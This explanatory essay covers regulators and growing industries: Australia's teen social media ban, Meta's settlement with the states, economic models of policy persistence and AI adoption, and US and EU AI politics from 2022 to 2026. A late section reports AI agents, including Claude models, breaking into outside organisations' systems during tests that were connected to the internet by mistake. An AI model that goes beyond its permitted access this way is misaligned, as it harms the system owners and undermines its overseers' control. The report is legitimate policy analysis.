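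An independent study in the *British Medical Journal* followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before Australia's ban until three months after it. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 per cent had used a fake account, and some had borrowed accounts from friends or family. About two-thirds had been given an age check, but often it only asked them to state their age. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 and did not change among the youngest.

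The government has not backed down so far, though three months is too short to judge whether the ban improves anyone's health. The government compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, which some teenagers also evade, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The regulator is investigating five platforms, and in June the government announced it would double the maximum fine. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey have moved towards similar laws.

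### Meta's settlement with the states

American courts began to hold social media companies responsible for harm to young users, which Congress had not done. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. That summer a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change its apps. Meta said it would appeal.

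The largest case came from a group of states that began investigating after the 2021 disclosures. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that 29 states sued Meta in federal court in 2023. They accused it of designing features that addict children, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from under-13s without their parents' consent. A trial for four of the states began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing on 26 August, the day after the head of Instagram testified and before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

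Meta's settlement covers 48 states. New Mexico had already won its own case, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms too weak, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*. The total of up to $18 billion combines an agreement with most of the states, worth about $17 billion, and a separate one with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

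The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- A daily limit of two hours, which only a parent can lift. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, specifies that it covers Facebook and Instagram together.
- A block on both apps from midnight to 6 am, again unless a parent lifts it.
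- No notifications at night or during school hours by default.
- No display of how many likes a post has, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- The option of a feed that no algorithm has personalised.

Meta must also improve its checks on users' ages, answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and give an independent auditor access to its records. These duties expire after ten years.

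The settlement leaves much of Meta's business as it was. The personalised feed remains the default, and EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained that the settlement does not address how Meta uses people's data. The payments are also small for a company of Meta's size. About $12.7 billion is certain, according to Scientific American. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 0.6 per cent a year of Meta's 2025 revenue.

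#### Why courts moved first

The states sued under existing rules against deceptive and unfair business practices and under the children's privacy law of 1998, so they did not need a new law. The leaders of one chamber of Congress can block a bill by refusing to schedule a vote, but no single official could stop dozens of attorneys general from suing. Section 230 was less of an obstacle because the states challenged Meta's own designs and statements, not only its users' posts.

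Lawsuits also gave the states evidence. EPIC reports that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages that Meta had to hand over before trial. State lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to release documents in much the same way. The Record reports that the head of the campaign group Common Sense Media called the settlement "social media's Big Tobacco moment".

The First Amendment was also less of a barrier, because a company can agree to limits that a legislature might not be allowed to impose. Calvert, a specialist in free speech law, notes that critics consider this a fault because some of the terms would probably fail in court if a statute required them.

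#### Money for bringing in rivals

The states receive about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks and together pay the same amount. Meta would then tighten its own limits to one hour a day and a block from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another.

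That is a reasonable point, but Meta would also lose fewer users to its rivals if they had to follow the same rules. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose particular rules on its competitors. Some critics call the Meta deal "regulatory capture via litigation". A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it.

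Like Philip Morris and DuPont, Meta came to support rules that would also bind its competitors, but it agreed only in the middle of a trial. The Daily Journal reported that the judge doubted the extra money would ever be paid, because YouTube and TikTok were not parties to the case. She entered the judgment the same day.

### Would earlier rules have made a better internet?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives money from large technology companies, doubts that governments missed an opportunity to regulate the internet early. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025) argues that people disagree about what a better internet would be. Some want platforms to remove more harmful posts, and others want them to remove fewer. Even people who share a goal disagree about the means, which ITIF says is why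 Congress has never passed a general privacy law. ITIF adds that rules often have unintended effects. If legislators can't settle these questions now, ITIF sees little reason to think they could have done so twenty years ago, when they knew less.

Congress passed the children's privacy law early, so it offers a partial test of early regulation. Many families got round it. In 2011 danah boyd and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American parents and found that 55 per cent of those with a 12-year-old said the child was on Facebook, which officially barred children under 13. Most of these parents had helped to create the account. The EU's privacy law of 2018 also had side effects. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimate that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but ITIF is right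 that the law did harm.

Yet twenty-five years later, the 1998 law gave the states one of their main claims against Meta, a use its drafters could not have planned. An early rule can give later officials some legal power even if some of its details are wrong, as the history of leaded gasoline also suggests.

ITIF's argument is weakest against rules that would have helped people learn. Legislators could have required companies to give researchers access to data, or to publish their own findings about children, without agreeing on what a better internet was. Either rule could have produced evidence years sooner, and both would have been easy to correct. Some companies have learned from their mistakes and improved, as ITIF says, but Meta did not introduce special accounts for teenagers on Instagram until 2024, twelve years after buying the app and a year after the states sued.

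No country regulated social media strictly from the start and then left it alone for twenty years, so nobody can say how much better or worse the result would have been. ITIF's argument also doesn't address political will, because early rules might have been unwise and still have been easier to pass.

### Answers to the five questions

| Question | Social media and children | Ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
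| How large was the industry at the first serious warning? | Tiny when Congress acted on privacy in 1998; Facebook's annual revenue was about $118 billion in 2021, the year of the Instagram disclosures | Small, since San Francisco ordered Uber to stop within months of its launch in 2010 |
| How long did a binding rule take? | Four months for children's privacy; from 2021, about four years for Australia's age limit and five for the Meta settlement; no new federal law in the US | Months in some European cities; eight years for New York's cap |
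| Who resisted? | Meta, Google and their trade groups, with civil liberties groups opposing some bills for their own reasons | Companies, riders and some drivers |
| Did a substitute exist? | Yes, the same apps with safer settings | Yes, licensed taxis, though many riders found them worse |
| What broke the resistance? | A whistleblower, angry parents and state lawsuits | Traffic and drivers' hardship in New York; courts and organised taxi owners in Germany |

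Congress's two attempts to protect children online offer the best comparison here. Congress passed the privacy law within months, when few companies had much to lose, but it has not finished the Kids Online Safety Act after more than four years. This supports the weak form of the claim, though not conclusively, because the Act's duty of care is more ambitious than the privacy law's consent requirement and raises harder questions about free speech.

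The strong form of the claim fails again, because Australia and the states acted when the industry was near its largest. But Australia could repeal its law, and Meta's duties end in ten years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told The Journal that lasting protection on every platform is "something only Congress can do".

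## Models of regulators racing a growing industry, 1999 to 2026

Several economists have modelled how a government should treat a technology whose dangers it does not yet understand. Others have modelled how firms come to depend on the policies that favour them. In 2025 Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford University, combined learning and political power in one argument. Regulators learn about a technology by watching it spread, but its spread also gives the industry the means to block a rule. This explains how the weak form of the claim could be true, but it does not show that regulators usually lose, because the result depends on how fast the evidence and the industry's political power each grow.

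### Why policies outlast their reasons

The economists Coate and Morris (1995) proposed in *Policy Persistence*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1999, that having a policy leads the people who gain from it to make investments that change what they will do to defend it. The usual explanation for a policy that outlives its purpose is that these people lobby to keep it. Coate and Morris found this incomplete because farmers who can lobby well enough to keep a subsidy could presumably have lobbied well enough to get it in the first place.

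In their model, one firm chooses between two lines of business, A and B. A government policy, such as a subsidy, makes B more profitable than A. Without the policy, A is more profitable. Changing from one to the other costs an amount *s*. The most the firm would pay a politician for the policy depends on where it already is:

- in A: profit in B with the policy − profit in A − *s*
- in B: profit in B with the policy − profit in A + *s*

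The difference is 2*s* because a firm in B has already paid for one move and would have to pay for another if the policy ended. The politician also becomes cheaper to persuade, because ending the policy would now waste money on a second move.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the firm earns $10 million a year in A and $13 million in B with the policy, moving costs $2 million, and the policy costs the public $8 million. The politician values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of national wealth. While the firm is in A, it would pay up to $1 million for the policy, but the politician would want $7 million, so the firm can't buy it. Once the firm is in B, it would pay up to $5 million and the politician would want $3 million, so the firm can keep the policy.

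Coate and Morris wrote about favours such as tariffs, but their reasoning extends to regulation if the absence of a rule counts as a favour. A firm that has built its product around the freedom to pollute or collect data will pay more to keep that freedom. How much it will pay depends on how much investment the rule would waste, which can be small even in a huge industry. This fits the history of car regulation, in which safety standards passed more easily than emission limits that threatened to stop production.

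Early rules can last for the same reason. Coate and Morris show that a lender who temporarily requires a policy change may make it permanent, because firms invest to suit the new conditions. The American ban on CFC spray cans worked similarly because it left producers with less business to defend.

The result depends on who lobbies. In the basic model only the firm lobbies, and Coate and Morris acknowledge that organised citizens could prevent the harmful policy by making offers of their own. If there are several firms, each may leave the lobbying to the others, and the policy can then lapse. The model also rules out voters reacting by electing someone harder to influence.

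### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might cause a disaster. In their model, each industry uses either the old technology or the new one, and if the disaster comes, some industries will be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

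Let *p* be the probability that a disaster is coming at all, and *λ* the rate at which it would arrive if so. Each year without a disaster is reassuring, so *p* falls:

change in *p* per year = −*λ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with *p* at 20 per cent and *λ* at 0.05, which means an average wait of twenty years. After twenty quiet years, *p* is down to about 8 per cent. An industry should adopt the new technology when

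gain this year > *p* × *λ* × chance of being unable to switch back × total future loss if stuck

The best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely. In the numerical example, half of the industries using the new technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and the damage would be one to five times what those industries produce. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

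In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, a short delay sacrifices little output compared with future output. The result holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. For less dangerous uses, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

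The 60-year figure also depends on the assumed discount rate being only slightly higher than the assumed growth rate of the loss. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, a permanent loss growing at 3.8 per cent is worth 500 times its first-year value, compared with 71 times for one growing at 2.6 per cent. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect more reliably than the number of years.

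Unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, with higher taxes in industries where the public would bear more of the damage or where firms are less likely to switch back. A government could also keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

They assume that society learns at the same speed however few industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only through use. In his model there are two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The regulator starts with a probability *p* that it is harmful and chooses *x*, the share of possible adoption to allow in the first period. If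 the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out is also *x*. When no harm appears, the new probability is

*p* × (1 − *x*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*)]

If nobody uses the technology, *x* is zero and the probability stays where it was. A ban therefore teaches the regulator nothing. When adoption is easy to reverse, the regulator should allow it in full if

*b* − *pd* + *k*(1 − *p*)*b* > 0

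where *k* is the weight given to the second period. The last term is the value of going on to use a technology that has turned out to be safe. Take a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. With learning, the limit rises to about 39 per cent. (The January 2024 draft states the general threshold with a sign error, but the payoff in its proof gives this result.)

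If adoption is impossible to reverse, caution has a value too. With the same numbers and a 20 per cent probability of harm, the regulator should allow only about 69 per cent of possible adoption at first. At 27 per cent, when it would otherwise allow none, it should allow a little under half in order to learn. Gans compares each case with what a regulator would do if it expected to learn nothing:

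| How the regulator learns | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Allow more at first | Allow less if optimistic, more if moderately pessimistic |
| In a laboratory, as time passes | No change | Allow less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs but less well where people change their behaviour in response. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but still affect society once everyone uses it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course in which the regulator first decides whether a new algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, and then uses the trial's results to release or withdraw it.

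Neither Acemoglu and Lensman nor Gans models lobbying. They ask what a government acting in the public interest should do, and assume it can do so. Gans also explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI will concentrate political power. These omissions matter a lot in practice, because a restriction that ought to last 40 years would have to survive ten American presidential elections.

### Callander's race

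Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, accepts that regulators learn mainly from use and adds the industry's political influence. Gans treats adoption as either reversible or irreversible, while Callander treats reversibility as changing over time. A government can easily reverse course while an industry is small, but the industry gains political strength as it grows and can eventually block intervention. The government therefore becomes less able to correct a mistake as it learns more about it.

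This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but the obstacle here is an interest group, whereas Collingridge emphasised the entrenchment of the technology itself. A government could pass the right rule for a familiar technology before the industry became strong, but when the technology is new, nobody yet knows what the right rule is.

Like Olson, Callander judges political strength by what organised groups can deliver and pays little attention to opinion polls. An industry's power has four sources:

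1. **Numbers.** The votes of people in the industry and in the businesses that supply it or buy from it.
2. **Message.** How much sympathy the public has for the industry.
3. **Money.** What it can spend on campaigns and lobbying.
4. **Coverage.** Where its votes are, given the electoral system. The truckers who worried Gerald Ford in 1971 mattered because a few of them lived in most congressional districts.

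A company can have a lot of one of these and little of the others, so anyone who judges its political power by its sales may greatly overestimate or underestimate it. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest contributor to the 2024 American elections because its biggest firms had enormous market valuations. AI companies and investors have since begun to spend heavily on campaigns too.

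Political power can also affect which technology survives. The first successful firms can lobby for technical standards that suit their methods. Later firms expect this and copy the leaders' approach, so fewer alternatives get tried. That would leave a regulator with fewer substitutes if the leading approach proved harmful.

Callander makes his case in a short chapter without equations or estimates. He explains how a regulator could lose, but readers can't use the chapter to judge how likely that is for any particular industry.

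### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers makes the race easier to see. Let the evidence about a technology's harms run from 0, when nobody knows anything, to 1, when everything is known. After *t* years it is

evidence = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/3)

so the remaining uncertainty halves every three years. The government needs a score of 0.6 before it can justify a rule, and it gets there after 4.0 years. The industry's political power starts at 0.1 and doubles every *d* years:

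power = 0.1 × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Above 0.5, the industry can block any rule.

| Years for uncertainty to halve | Years for power to double (*d*) | Enough evidence after | Industry can block after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4.0 years | 4.6 years | A window of about eight months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.0 years | 3.5 years | No window |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years | A window of about ten months |

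A modest change in how fast the industry's power grows or how fast uncertainty falls can determine whether the government has a window to regulate. With these thresholds, it has one if the doubling time of power is more than about 0.57 times the halving time of uncertainty.

Requiring less proof also helps. If the government in the second row could act at 0.5 instead of 0.6, it would be ready after 3.0 years and have about six months to pass a rule. The appeals court's 1976 ruling on lead similarly let the EPA act on less proof.

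The example treats evidence and power as separate, but Callander attributes both to growth. If faster growth speeds up each by a third from the first row, enough evidence arrives after 3.0 years and the industry can block regulation after 3.5, so the government's window shrinks to about six months. In this example, fast growth closes the window only if it increases the industry's power faster than it increases the government's knowledge.

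Real political power can't keep doubling. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) models how market power and political power strengthen each other, and finds that this feedback has a limit.

### What companies tell regulators

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) explains why a regulator may learn little from asking the companies developing a technology, even though they usually know the most about it. In the paper's model, a regulator decides whether to allow an innovation. One established firm dominates the existing market, and newcomers hope to replace it. All the firms know how good each product would be, but the regulator does not. If the regulator approves the innovation, the firm with the best product takes the whole market.

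A newcomer earns nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even if the innovation is harmful. The regulator therefore learns nothing about safety from its recommendation. The established firm is more trustworthy because it also does well without the innovation and never recommends a harmful one. But it stays quiet about a beneficial innovation if a rival would win the market. Its chance of winning falls from one in two with two equally capable firms to one in ten with ten, so the regulator learns less as competition increases.

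In Callander and Li's model, the established firm conceals good news rather than harms. Their historical example is FM radio in the 1930s. RCA, which dominated AM radio, told the Federal Communications Commission that FM would interfere with AM and television. The commission restricted FM, and listeners waited more than a decade for a better service.

When the regulator would approve an innovation without further information, the main risk is harm. The established firm may object because the innovation is harmful, or only because a rival would win. The regulator can't tell which, and it approves if any newcomer wants it to. AI is closer to this case, since most governments let companies release new models without asking permission.

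The model covers only claims that the regulator cannot check. It therefore leaves out test results and internal documents, which a regulator can verify. This is partly why the documents that states obtained from tobacco companies and Meta were so valuable.

### Two remedies and their problems

Callander's first remedy is to give an agency clear authority over AI before the industry becomes powerful. The agency could then wait to learn what rules are needed. To take away its authority, the industry would need a new law, which usually takes 60 votes in the US Senate. Callander asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. He thinks a new agency would reduce the risk of capture by the industry. A more modest option is to give the authority to an existing agency, as long as Congress says clearly which one,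 so that companies can't choose the friendliest regulator.

The histories of lead and CFCs support him, because the EPA's legal powers helped it overcome large industries. But an agency's protection depends on the law behind it, which Congress can change. In 1976, Congress took away the Consumer Product Safety Commission's power over cigarettes before the commission had used it. In 2025, the Trump administration ordered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop most of its work, and Congress cut the cap on its funding by almost half through a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster.

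The second remedy is to let the industry grow but keep the sources of its power in different firms. A government might separate the companies with the most money from those that employ many people or sell a popular product. Callander suggests that the choice to regulate large language models or the apps built on them could influence where such divisions form. A similar division formed in the leaded gasoline industry once General Motors had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation.

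Separate firms can still cooperate, as Uber and Lyft did in California. Callander hopes that a divided industry will reveal more to policymakers as its members lobby against one another, but in his earlier model with Li, more competition means that the regulator learns less. Breaking up an industry might therefore slow the growth of both its power and the government's knowledge.

### Dependence without lobbying

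Both remedies would do less good if firms could gain political power without lobbying. In their 2026 discussion paper *Market Power Is Power*, the economists Gratton and Lee argue that firms can do this through the technology they choose.

In another invented example, a product causes pollution that costs each consumer $2. With one production method, the product costs $5 to make, or $6 under a rule against the pollution. Consumers would vote for the rule, since it costs them $1 and saves them $2. With a second method, the product costs $5.50, or $9 under the rule. Consumers would then vote against the rule, since it would cost them $3.50 to save $2. A firm that expects this may choose the second method, even though it is less efficient, and avoid regulation without spending anything on politics.

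Gratton and Lee find that this strategy works best for firms with a large market share, which determines how many voters a rule would hurt, and high profit margins, which let the firm afford an inefficient method. Handing the decision to experts doesn't solve the problem if a simple majority can overrule them later, so they favour rules that only a supermajority can change. Callander's early agency would not normally meet that condition. Their opening example is Uber, whose former head of public policy said the company had "weaponized our customers". However, Uber won over its riders with a service they liked, which is not quite the same as deliberately choosing a technology that would be expensive to regulate.

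Customers' dependence on a product can also delay evidence of its faults. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a business that has built its work around one company's AI. The business has less reason to look for faults because it would struggle to leave or get compensation if it found any. The AI company then meets the visible requirements and does little more. With the paper's illustrative values, the chance of harm is 37 per cent when switching costs are high and 27 per cent when they are low, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero.

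### Evidence and omissions

American data support one link in Callander's argument, from market power to political activity. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti combined records of mergers from 1999 to 2017 with data on lobbying and campaign spending. Mergers were associated with more lobbying, and there was some evidence of larger campaign contributions. Their theory allowed for either an increase or a decrease, so the finding is informative. But a merger is a different kind of growth from the rise of a new industry, and more lobbying does not necessarily mean weaker rules.

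The shale studies examine a different link, the effect of new income on election results. They support Callander's emphasis on numbers and coverage, but they do not test the race between regulators and industry, because the main harm was already known.

Callander's race also leaves out several things that decided earlier cases, such as focusing events, which can suddenly reduce an industry's power. In the second row of the worked example, the industry's power has reached 0.63 after four years, and the government has just gathered enough evidence. If a scandal then cut that power by a third, the government would have about four months before the industry could block a rule again. It could act in that time only if it had a rule ready.

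Callander considers competition among AI companies, but in earlier cases some of an industry's most effective opponents were businesses in other industries. Car makers needed unleaded gasoline, and insurers sued to save the airbag rule. A growing technology can create more such opponents by taking other businesses' customers or raising their costs.

Callander's list includes public hostility only as the absence of a good message. Growth can cause that hostility directly, as when New York's streets filled with hired cars and drivers began to support a cap. The industry there was gaining customers and opponents at the same time, so it is misleading to model its power as a single rising curve.

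Courts can act even when an industry has enough allies in the legislature to block a bill, as the states' cases against tobacco companies and Meta showed. Courts can also take away a regulator's power, and the major questions doctrine makes this more likely when the industry is large.

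## AI politics as the industry grew, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, much of the American stock market depended on AI, and the technology's harms were still coming to light. Government efforts to restrain AI did not decline steadily over this period, as one would expect if commercial success steadily weakened political will. American and European governments retreated in 2024 and 2025. But US states began passing safety laws in late 2025, when the industry was far larger than before, and in November 2026 voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them. Congress had still passed no law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

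### Growth and government action, year by year

| Year | The AI business | Government action in the US and EU |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ChatGPT launches on 30 November. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, is worth about $0.4 trillion | The EU debates an AI law first proposed in 2021; the White House publishes principles that bind nobody |
| 2023 | ChatGPT reaches 100 million weekly users; OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of about $2 billion a year | President Joe Biden orders developers to report safety tests of their largest models; EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
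| 2024 | 300 million weekly users; about $6 billion | The AI Act becomes law; California's governor vetoes a safety bill, SB 1047 |
| 2025 | 800 million weekly users; more than $20 billion; Nvidia passes $5 trillion | President Donald Trump cancels Biden's order; the Senate rejects a freeze on state AI laws; California and New York pass safety laws; the European Commission proposes delaying part of the AI Act |
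| 2026 | Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, takes in $16.3 billion in six months and lists its shares at a value of $1.3 trillion | Illinois requires independent audits; the Commission gains the power to fine developers; Congress passes no law on frontier models |

Companies invested far ahead of these sales. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and more than $400 billion in 2025. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. The 92 per cent figure overstates how much growth depended on this investment, because the United States imports much of the equipment and imports do not add to GDP. By the end of 2025, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the value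 of the S&P 500 share index.

AI developers depended heavily on investors. According to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 14 times that of a year earlier, but the company lost $80.7 billion. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the flotation went ahead in November but did not calm a nervous market.

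Government action on AI did not fall steadily as dependence on the technology rose each year. The sharpest change in federal policy came in January 2025, when Trump replaced Biden. The industry was hardly larger than in December, so the change of party explains the timing better than industry growth does.

### The veto of SB 1047

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, OpenAI was lobbying against a California safety bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, takes this as evidence that the industry's early support for regulation was superficial.

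California's bill SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over disasters. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were very concerned about the bill's effect on "the innovation economy of California". He vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

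The letter is direct evidence that politicians weighed the industry's economic importance against a rule, even in the party that usually favours regulation. Newsom also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But his main stated objection was that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Some academics with no stake in the companies also opposed the bill, and no disaster of the kind it aimed to prevent had yet happened.

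The number of organisations lobbying the US federal government on AI rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period, still a small fraction of Meta's. These increases are evidence that more organisations had an interest in AI policy, but not that they all wanted weaker rules.

### Attempts to override state laws

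Much of the industry then turned to preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's argument that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Senate opposition was weaker than the vote suggests. A compromise had collapsed the night before, and even Ted Cruz of Texas, the provision's leading supporter, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. But the provision did have opponents in both parties, and 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against it.

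Supporters of preemption also had an economic argument. On 24 November 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, and wrote on X, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." Sacks did not mention regulation in the post, so it doesn't prove that fear of a recession stopped any particular rule. But the White House was then preparing an order against state AI laws. Trump signed it on 11 December, directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order could not cancel a state law by itself.

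Members of Congress drafted several AI bills in 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

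Supporters of preemption therefore had to offer more and more in return. The 2025 freeze included no federal safety rules. Sixteen months later, Senate negotiators were willing to give the government a veto over new models. Hashim and colleagues report that in November 2026 Trahan released a version that set a federal floor. A floor normally sets a minimum that states may exceed, which is close to the opposite of what the industry had asked for.

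### State laws after the veto

Newsom signed a new safety law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. Both laws require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both weaker than the bills that came before them. SB 53 does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum first fine down to $1 million and removed the prohibition. Colorado postponed the start of its 2024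 law against discrimination by AI systems from February to June 2026.

This dilution supports the weak form of the claim. But California went from having no law to having one while the industry was growing very fast. In 2026 Illinois also passed a law, which will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon begin to designate and oversee organisations that check AI risks. Learning may explain part of California's change, since Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after his veto, and their report recommended more openness from developers.

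### Delay and enforcement in Europe

Few frontier developers are European, so the EU had fewer existing AI jobs and profits to protect than the United States, but its leaders hoped to attract more of the industry. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a planned law on liability for harm from AI. The AI Now Institute blames electoral shifts to the right, a growing tendency to treat AI as a security matter, and pressure from the Trump administration. In July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. Many of these companies use AI rather than develop it.

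In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices would start as late as August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay in 2026. The Commission argued, correctly, that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready. Economic hopes made the delay attractive, but a regulator without them might also have postponed the rules.

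The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe gained these powers over the richest AI companies in the same year that it delayed rules affecting thousands of ordinary businesses, possibly because the richest companies were mostly American, while the ordinary businesses employed people and were represented in parliament in every European country.

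### AI agents break into outside systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models entered real systems during security tests that had been connected to the internet by mistake. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had done similar things.

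These incidents focused politicians' attention on AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that by September the leaders of all the major AI companies were calling for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump responded that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. The industry's leaders were asking for a law and the president was resisting it, the reverse of most earlier cases. Rouhandeh (2026) suggests in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that he resisted because the administration had staked its economic programme on AI. A government's hopes of growth can therefore weaken its will to regulate even when companies say they would accept a rule. Not all companies would accept one, however. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call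 that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

In October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, and the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the force ordered a report on AI risks and asked an official to set up a system for reporting incidents.

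None of this bound any company. After the deaths at Bayway in 1924, cities and states banned leaded gasoline within weeks, but Congress had passed nothing four months after the first AI disclosures. One difference is that the AI break-ins apparently killed no one. The executive branch had acted quickly in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls, which were written for other purposes, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who regard this kind of presidential action as less transparent and less stable than an ordinary law.

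### Campaign money on both sides

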